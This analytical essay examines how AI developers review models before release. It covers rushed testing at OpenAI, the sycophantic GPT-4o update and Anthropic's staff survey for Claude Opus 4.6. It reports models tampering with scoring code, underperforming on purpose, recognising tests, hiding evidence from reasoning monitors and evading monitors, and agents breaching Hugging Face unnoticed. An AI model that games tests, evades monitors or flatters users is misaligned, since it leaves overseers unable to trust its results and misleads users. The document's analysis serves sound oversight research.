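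Microsoft bypassed the safety board in the Indian test, and in Murati's account, Altman allegedly told a colleague that a model could skip the board too. Giving the board's members a stronger vote would not have helped in either case, because they never got to vote. Any power to stop a release depends on requiring the engineers who switch a model on for users to see the approval first.

### Whether reviewers should have a veto

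The case for a binding veto starts with how easily OpenAI's chief executive can ignore advice under the company's rules. A chief executive who rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) doesn't have to give written reasons or tell the public, and can choose a different SAG the following year. If the reviewers had a veto, leadership would have to persuade them or fix the problem.

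A veto would also change how builders behave before anyone used it. Builders who know that reviewers can stop a launch have a reason to show them the model early and leave time to fix problems. If reviewers can only advise, builders may treat the review as paperwork to finish before launch.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that it makes one person responsible. OpenAI's framework says explicitly that leadership accepts the residual risk. If reviewers approved a model that then caused a disaster, the chief executive could blame them for clearing it, and they could blame the chief executive for giving them too little time. This objection is strong in principle, but having a single responsible person is only useful if others can find out what that person knew. Without a record of the reviewers' advice, an executive can still say that nobody raised the problem clearly.

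Over-blocking is another concern. Reviewers get the blame for an accident but seldom for a delay, so they may stop releases over very small risks. An invented example shows what is at stake:

1. A month's delay would cost a company $50 million and would certainly fix a suspected fault.
2. If the fault is real and the company releases the model anyway, the company will lose $1 billion. On its own account it should delay if the chance of a real fault is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of $1 billion is $50 million.
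3. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding accidents would delay even if the chance were one in a million. On these numbers, the company would pay $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $1,000.
4. Now suppose the fault would also cause $9 billion of harm to people outside the company. The total loss is $10 billion, and a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.5 per cent.

Over-blocking does occur in the third step. But severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, would fall mostly on people outside the company, so if the chance of a fault is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, a delay that looks excessive to the company is right for everyone else. Executives' complaints about over-blocking should therefore carry somewhat less weight.

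The most damaging objection to a veto is that leadership would have a strong reason to appoint reviewers who would never use it. OpenAI's leadership already chooses the SAG's members every year. A veto held by such reviewers could be worse than honest advice, because the public would trust an approval that meant very little. JPMorgan's Model Review Group had the power to refuse models, and its approval made a bad one look sound. An AI developer that gave its reviewers a veto would need to protect them as JPMorgan later protected its chief risk officer, by requiring directors to approve any appointment or dismissal. The reviewers would probably also need terms longer than a year.

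### Written overrides and narrower vetoes

A compromise would let leadership overrule the reviewers, but only in writing. The chief executive would state the reviewers' recommendation, the reasons for rejecting it and any substitute safeguards. The reviewers could add a reply, and both documents would go to the board committee early enough for the directors to intervene before the release.

OpenAI could adopt this with few changes, since it already documents the SAG's reasoning and its board can already reverse a decision. It would need to add leadership's written reasons and send them to the SSC automatically, so that the directors no longer depended on someone choosing to tell them. The chief executive would remain responsible for the decision. Writing out the reasons would take an hour or two, but signing them would be riskier, since a court or regulator might one day read them.

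Making overrides harder for leadership could also backfire, because company lawyers might advise reviewers not to put a clear objection in writing, or executives might press them to withdraw one before it became a formal recommendation. A year without overrides could then mean either that leadership always followed the advice or that nobody dared to give unwelcome advice. Letting reviewers send their original draft to the board would help, unless they were too worried about their jobs to write it.

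A delaying veto is somewhat stronger. A negative recommendation would hold up the release until the board committee had voted on it, so leadership could not proceed alone. A deadline of perhaps a week would keep either side from stalling. The committee would need directors who are available at short notice and can follow a technical dispute, which is one reason Christiano's appointment could matter.

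Reviewers could also have an absolute veto over a release on a few factual grounds, such as when required tests were unfinished or the model about to be released was not the one they had tested. The chief executive would still decide whether a known risk was acceptable, but could not override a veto over missing tests. This veto would be less likely to block releases unnecessarily, because the builders could lift it by completing the work.

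The narrow veto and the written override would work well together, as long as both applied to attempts to skip a review. If OpenAI had required a signed exception from its lawyers, Murati could have asked to see it instead of having to judge whether Altman was telling the truth.

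## GPT-4o and o3, tested in days

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for more tests before a release, but a fixed launch date may leave little time to run them. In May 2024, OpenAI staff had one week to test a new model, GPT-4o, for catastrophic risks. In April 2025, some testers of a later model, o3, reportedly had less than a week. Late that month, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its testers, then withdrew it within days.

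### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had introduced in December 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

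Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but defended the tests, confirmed the one-week figure. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could begin as soon as the team had the model.

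He had also anticipated the problem. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This was a sensible precaution. A bad result could change the model without moving the launch date, so leaders had less reason to resist one. But OpenAI's plan depended on getting a clearly alarming result within a week. Test results are often puzzling, and testers have to run more tests to find out what they mean. The Preparedness team had also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

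OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

Outside testers had longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 of them, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. They started about two months before the launch and finished well after it. OpenAI published the card, the main report on the model's safety, on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after people could start using the model.

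Nobody told the Post that the tests had missed a dangerous capability, and even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. But that expectation was a poor reason to hurry the tests, and JPMorgan's reviewers had made the same mistake with the bank's new risk model.

### Days for o3, and the wrong checkpoint

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testers' time from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, but testers of o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put the time at less than a week in some cases and quoted a current tester: "This is when we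 should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI released o3, which reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April (Fortune, 2025).

Critics who use GPT-4 as a comparison make its review look slightly better than it was, since Microsoft was already trying the model on users in India in 2022 without the joint safety board's approval. But the length of the review seems to have mattered. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), a brief summary of the same reporting. With only a week, testers would have had to work far faster to find them.

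Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said automated tests had made reviews more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the reports of reduced testing were not very fair.

Automation does help with rare faults. METR, a research non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of its attempts at tasks. If every attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of cheating, testers have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. A computer can run 300 attempts overnight, which a team of people could not.

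But the rate varied widely between tasks. In one, o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, and METR caught it tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Sometimes o3 altered the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. Two dozen attempts at this task revealed more than hundreds of attempts at a task where the model has no opportunity to cheat. Automation saves only part of the time people need to choose the right task and recognise a suspicious score.

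The sources also complained that testers received checkpoints the company was still developing. A former technical employee called testing these bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final version.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives some support to both sides. METR tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days and had only a subset of OpenAI's internal results to help it interpret its own. Outside testers who looked for unsafe answers about images used several near-final checkpoints, and OpenAI combined their results. But OpenAI says that it also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates, and its own staff ran a last round of automated tests on them. The released version was therefore tested, but METR did its slower, more thorough work on earlier checkpoints.

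The 15 days also show that not every tester was as rushed as the Financial Times's sources. By OpenAI's account, METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model.

A small difference between checkpoints matters most when a model is close to a capability threshold, as o3 was. The SAG placed it below the High threshold in all three areas that OpenAI tracks, but the system card describes the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have met that threshold. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An earlier checkpoint only slightly weaker than the released model could fall below a threshold that the released model crosses.

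The remaining complaint concerned fine-tuning, or giving a model extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous uses, such as biological weapons work, to see what someone determined to misuse them could achieve. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

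For o3, OpenAI tested a version trained not to refuse requests. This can reveal dangerous knowledge that the public version would withhold, but it does not show how much more dangerous the model would become with extra training in biology. The day before o3 came out, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework that made its rule on testing models with such training easier to satisfy, and o3 was the first model the new rule applied to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the framework overall, but Obsolete reported his complaint that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test these fine-tuned models.

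### An update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April, eight days after it released o3, OpenAI began to replace the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version agreed with them far too readily, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

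OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score can favour flattery. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

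Before a launch, experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said this one "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small group of users and compared the results with those of the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

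OpenAI's leaders therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. They launched it, which the company later called "the wrong call". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to The Decoder, the previous version also had problems with sycophancy.

The New York Times published a fuller account in November 2025, for which its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The update was one of several candidates and was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users were more likely to come back to it every day, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the article.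 The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users too heavily. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The employees' account seems to conflict with OpenAI's post-mortem, which said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never used the word "sycophancy" in its test feedback. But if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted, and the decision to ignore it is harder to excuse. The employees are unnamed, so their account is difficult to check, and OpenAI had an incentive to describe the warning as vague.

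The decision still has a reasonable defence. Testers often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped for every bad impression would seldom release anything. Data from many users may look like better evidence than the feelings of a few employees.

An A/B test of this kind cannot distinguish a sound model from a flattering one, because users may like both. Suppose that 10 per cent of updates are too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 updates, testers will be uneasy about 6 flattering ones and 18 sound ones, so their unease raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10 to 25 per cent. A good A/B result leaves that chance at 25 per cent if users like flattering and sound models equally, and raises it if they like flattering models more.

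These numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on their exact values. OpenAI needed to see that users' ratings could not settle its testers' doubts, whereas a test designed to detect sycophancy might have. That did not require trusting the testers' taste over the users'. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process did not include a sycophancy test.

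OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial with volunteers for some releases.

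The new rule gives testers' impressions a formal weight they had lacked, but leaves open who decides that a behaviour is bad enough. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, named deception as one of them. A later section examines that decision.

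### Too little time or too little weight

More time would probably have improved the reviews of GPT-4o and o3. With a second or third week, testers could have followed up odd results and repeated their slower work on the version that OpenAI was about to release. The gap in competence came mostly from limited time and access. The testers' skill was less in doubt, since OpenAI had hired expert evaluators and METR had caught o3 cheating.

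Extra weeks of testing would have helped less with the flattering GPT-4o update. The testers already sensed that something was wrong, and OpenAI's leaders preferred the evidence from users. A guaranteed review period would not have forced them to choose differently, but it might have helped indirectly by giving the testers time to measure the problem they sensed. Many hunches are concerns that nobody has had time to investigate fully, so a company that hurries its reviewers will also hear more objections that are easy to dismiss.

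JPMorgan's reviewers failed in both ways in a single review. They skipped a comparison that might have exposed the formula error, and they recognised the danger of manual spreadsheets but let the bank use the model.

The evidence about incentives at OpenAI is thinner. The Post's sources feared retaliation for talking to a newspaper, but that doesn't prove they feared it for raising concerns at work, and some employees did complain internally at the time. The Model Behavior team had spent years shaping ChatGPT's tone, so by the standard of the 2011 bank guidance it was partly reviewing its own work, yet it still objected to HH. The people who made the decision probably had a stronger incentive to overlook the fault, because a version that brought users back every day was good for the business.

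Internal reviewers may have influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features while safety work continued. The decision looks like conditional approval, but Held did not say whether a reviewer's finding had prompted it. The withdrawal of the flattering update is a weaker example, because OpenAI had launched the update despite its testers' warning and withdrew it after seeing how the model behaved with the public.

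### Whether reviews have become longer

Held said in July 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time, but the complaints about o3 followed nine months later. Conditions for outside testers then improved. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, whereas it had tested o3 over 15 days. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because METR may have had access to o3 for longer than it spent testing it.

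For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave outside testers selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards, though some versions were still early checkpoints. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that METR had written to find out whether METR's measurements might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward".

In June 2026, METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the complaint about testing earlier checkpoints did not apply (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI shared information about incidents inside the company. METR did not state how long it had for the review. OpenAI reviewed the findings before publication. METR said that OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, but cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

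Newer models may take longer to review because they can do more. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated about an hour and a half for o3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, on a newer set of tasks, it estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, and it considered neither figure robust. Longer tasks generally take longer to run and to check for cheating, so four weeks with a model in 2026 may allow a less thorough review than four weeks did in 2025.

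In December 2025, OpenAI executives denied that competition had led them to rush GPT-5.2 and told Fortune (2025) that selected customers had already had the model for several weeks. This early access is not evidence of a longer safety review, because the customers, who included the legal AI start-up Harvey, were helping to test the model's performance.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers offer certain frontier models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI postponed the model's full public launch that month at the government's request, but said that this level of government access and oversight should not become permanent. The scheme gives time to government testers, but not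 necessarily to OpenAI's own.

By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The slower pace could mean longer reviews, but the company might instead be spending the extra time building safeguards or repairing models, while its reviewers still get the final version a few days before launch.

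On the available evidence, METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o3, and still better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's own reviewers have gained time. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing, with each system card, the dates when its reviewers received the final checkpoint and when its leadership approved the launch. Reviewers at Anthropic have also worked under time pressure, as the next section describes.

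## Claude Opus 4.6 and the competence of reviewers

More time is of limited help to reviewers who understand a model far less well than its builders do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described the difficulties of reviewing it in unusual detail. Most of the automated tests of whether the model could do an AI researcher's job had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company had also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it.

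### Technical parity with builders

The builders are a natural yardstick for reviewers' competence. Reviewers have technical parity if they match the builders in four respects:

1. Skill: they can get the model to perform as well as its builders can, and they notice when a test has gone wrong.
2. Access: they can test the version the company will release, as well as versions without safeguards, and can read the model's reasoning and records of its use inside the company.
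3. Computing power: they have enough chips to run long tasks many times.
4. Knowledge of the training run: they know what the model learned from, which behaviour its training rewarded and what went wrong along the way.

A test result can depend heavily on the skill of the people running the test. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Reviewers who had only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model could do slightly less than a day of expert work, when it could do more than a week's.

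Knowing how a model was trained helps reviewers decide what to test. Before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI had started to reward answers that users liked. A reviewer who knew this had good reason to test for flattery.

Anthropic's reviewers had good access to Opus 4.6. They tested several checkpoints, including versions without safeguards and the final release candidate, and based their assessment on the highest score any checkpoint achieved. But the slowest tests, in which people worked with the model for days, used an earlier checkpoint, much as METR's tests of o3 had. Anthropic compared the earlier checkpoint's automated test scores with the release candidate's and concluded that the two had similar dangerous capabilities.

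The biology and cybersecurity teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel wrote up the results. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement.

### Tests that Opus 4.6 had outgrown

Under Anthropic's safety framework at the time, a model reached one of the capability thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep pace.

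Most of Anthropic's tests for such thresholds are rule-out tests, meaning that reviewers can conclude a model lacks the capability if it fails. A pass doesn't settle whether the model has the capability, because a model may complete short, well-defined tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Level at which the test stops ruling the capability out | Still useful? |
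|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up machine-learning code (best result, standard scaffold) | 190 times | 100 times | No |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 4 times | No |
| Small research projects (weighted score) | 0.61 | 0.60 | No |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower error is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language (complex tests passed) | 66% | 90% | Yes |

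Anthropic said its automated tests of Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research were mostly saturated and no longer provided useful evidence for ruling that ability out. It could also no longer use its existing cybersecurity tests to track progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges in one public set when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's safety framework had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so the company did not have to decide whether the model had crossed one.

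In biology, the automated tests for the higher of two thresholds were also largely saturated, and the reviewers turned to trials with people. In one trial, experts with doctoral-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the newer model was not necessarily less helpful.

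Anthropic previously regarded an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, which made the threshold harder for a model to cross. The result was well above both figures, so the change made no difference this time. If a later result falls between them, the reviewers will need to defend the change to someone who had no part in making it.

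### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic based its judgement about automated AI research mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that better scaffolding and tools would turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

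Several of the five who gave the more worrying answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, some by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

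METR examined the survey, including its original questions, when it reviewed a broader Anthropic risk report that relied on the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. The accurate result after follow-up was therefore 15 out of 16, with one unclear. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

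METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent and one who put it at 0.1 per cent would have ticked the same box. Even if everyone had ticked it, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people write in any figure.

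The sample was also small. If Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random and all had said no, up to about 17 per cent of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The small sample size matters less because Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most of its research areas.

Anthropic also looked at how staff used the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than a forecast because other people can examine them. They also fit the survey's written comments, in which staff said the model struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code.

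METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and on months of public use in which no credible report had emerged of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had that record when it released the model.

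### Expert evidence from people with a stake

Anthropic's researchers know what an entry-level colleague does and had tried to get Opus 4.6 to do some of that work, while outsiders would have had to guess what the job involves and how well the model does it. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but the Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included others. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well.

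The same employees work for the company that wanted to release the model, and many may hold its shares. They read in the survey's opening line that the survey would be a main input on whether Opus 4.6 needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

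People with a stake in a product may also err the other way and exaggerate its abilities out of pride. The average respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 152 per cent. METR was already sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

Checking only the worrying answers was a clearer source of bias, even if nobody intended it. Suppose one in five answers was mistaken, among yeses and noes alike. Rechecking all 16 would on average change one of the five yeses to a no and about two of the noes to yeses, leaving about six yeses, whereas rechecking only the yeses would leave four. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, but talking to the colleague running the review is still more awkward than filling in a form.

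Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it still prepared a separate report on sabotage risks, which the next section covers. This reduced the stakes of the judgment, because crossing the threshold would have required much the same work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with the decision to release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but he wrote of how such decisions were made that "the system for that has broken down". He added that everyone else's system was worse.

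### Repairing the tests with the model they measure

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company recognised that a model with harmful goals could use this work to influence the tests meant to expose it.

Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, calls this reasoning circular because Opus 4.6 had helped to search for that evidence.

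The criticism is partly right, because evidence from software the model had repaired cannot fully show that the model's risk is low. But the argument about training does not depend on that software, and outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.6. The case for low risk is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still has some support.

An ordinary mistake is more likely than sabotage. Anthropic warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, and an error in scoring code can go unnoticed for as long as JPMorgan's spreadsheet error did. Banks must have someone independent review any validation work done by a model's own builders, and the same rule would be sensible here. A person, or an older model with a longer record, could check every change to the scoring code and rerun a sample of the tests with the original version.

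Models can also improve reviews. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its AI research tests, and found grading failures and two tasks in which Opus 4.6 had broken the rules. Staff had found the same rule-breaking in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts themselves. A review without AI would probably miss more, since nobody can read every transcript.

### Later models and a different method

By July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had changed both its threshold for automated AI research and its evidence. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The first condition is much harder to meet than replacing one junior researcher. The second partly addresses METR's objection that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of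 it.

Anthropic no longer relied on a staff survey for this judgement. It gave the most weight to its employees' daily use of Opus 5 before release, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It also used an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's previous frontier model, scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Anthropic included the old research tests only for comparison, since Opus 5 had beaten the top human level on all but two of them.

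Impressions from daily use cover more people and a wider range of work than 16 questionnaires, but they are harder to check. METR could criticise the survey because it had a fixed question and a count of the answers, which impressions lack. Anthropic also publishes only part of its measures of research speed, for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore have less to examine than they did in February, although Anthropic's reviewers may know more.

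Some tests can still distinguish between the newest models. In a long, open-ended biology task, Mythos 5 produced all 30 requested designs. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Tasks like this take longer to run and more skill to mark than exam questions, so reviewers will need more time and computing power as short tests stop distinguishing between models.

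### Test recognition and less revealing reasoning

Even reviewers who fully match the developers' technical skill can be misled by a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a system card passage quoted by Zvi, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the May 2026 model of that name, says the model talked about being tested more often than other recent models, although data from one automated testing tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic again found elevated levels of test recognition in Opus 5, but lower than in some other recent models. It had tried to make its tests more realistic by using its own code and real work sessions, and thought test recognition was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

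An example with invented numbers shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Reviewers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent of tests. Over 300 tests, their chance of seeing it at least once would be 26 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the model recognised none of them.

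Reviewers can also read a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This has helped them catch cheating and deception. Traces became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control what appeared in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information.

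OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade the company's monitors. The model deliberately underperformed in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for rule-out tests, which work only if a model that fails a task is unable to do it. OpenAI's overview gives no success rates for these attempts, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

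There are good reasons not to read too much into the result. Astra was following instructions to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign that it concealed coded messages in its reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI takes as evidence that Astra is better behaved. It may well be, but if the monitors that raised the flags relied partly on reasoning traces, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

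Monitoring can also fail when nobody has asked a model to evade it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the monitoring systems did not alert the researchers running the evaluation and OpenAI learned of the breach a week later.

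### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Reviewers depend on their company's leaders for chips. The best-documented dispute about this involved OpenAI's Superalignment team, a research team created in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to the promised 20 per cent. It got a far smaller allocation from the normal quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.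 The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. A second-hand figure, from daily.dev's summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent.

The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later quadrupled, the pledged amount would be 5 per cent of it. OpenAI could in theory have kept the pledge by 2027, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

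The Superalignment team did long-term research, not release reviews, so its experience does not prove that OpenAI's release reviewers lack computing power. OpenAI has also put substantial computing power into safety since then. It now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and it describes the computing power this requires as significant.

The episode shows that a team's competence can depend on its influence. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. He stopped working at OpenAI after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of the sources said the team's chip shortage then got worse. A skilled team that has to ask product leaders before every large experiment will probably run fewer of them.

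### Whether builders make the best reviewers

People often respond to demands for independence by arguing that those who build frontier models, or used to, are best able to review them. This argument has considerable merit, because builders know which parts of the training run went badly and have the practice needed to get the best performance from a model, as the experimental scaffold did for Opus 4.6. An independent reviewer without this knowledge and practice may approve a dangerous model in good faith.

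Former builders seem the obvious compromise, and people do move between the two kinds of work. They have the skill, but their knowledge of training runs goes out of date within a few model generations, and they may share the builders' assumptions. JPMorgan's reviewers expected a more sophisticated model to be more accurate, and more experience building such models would not necessarily have changed that expectation.

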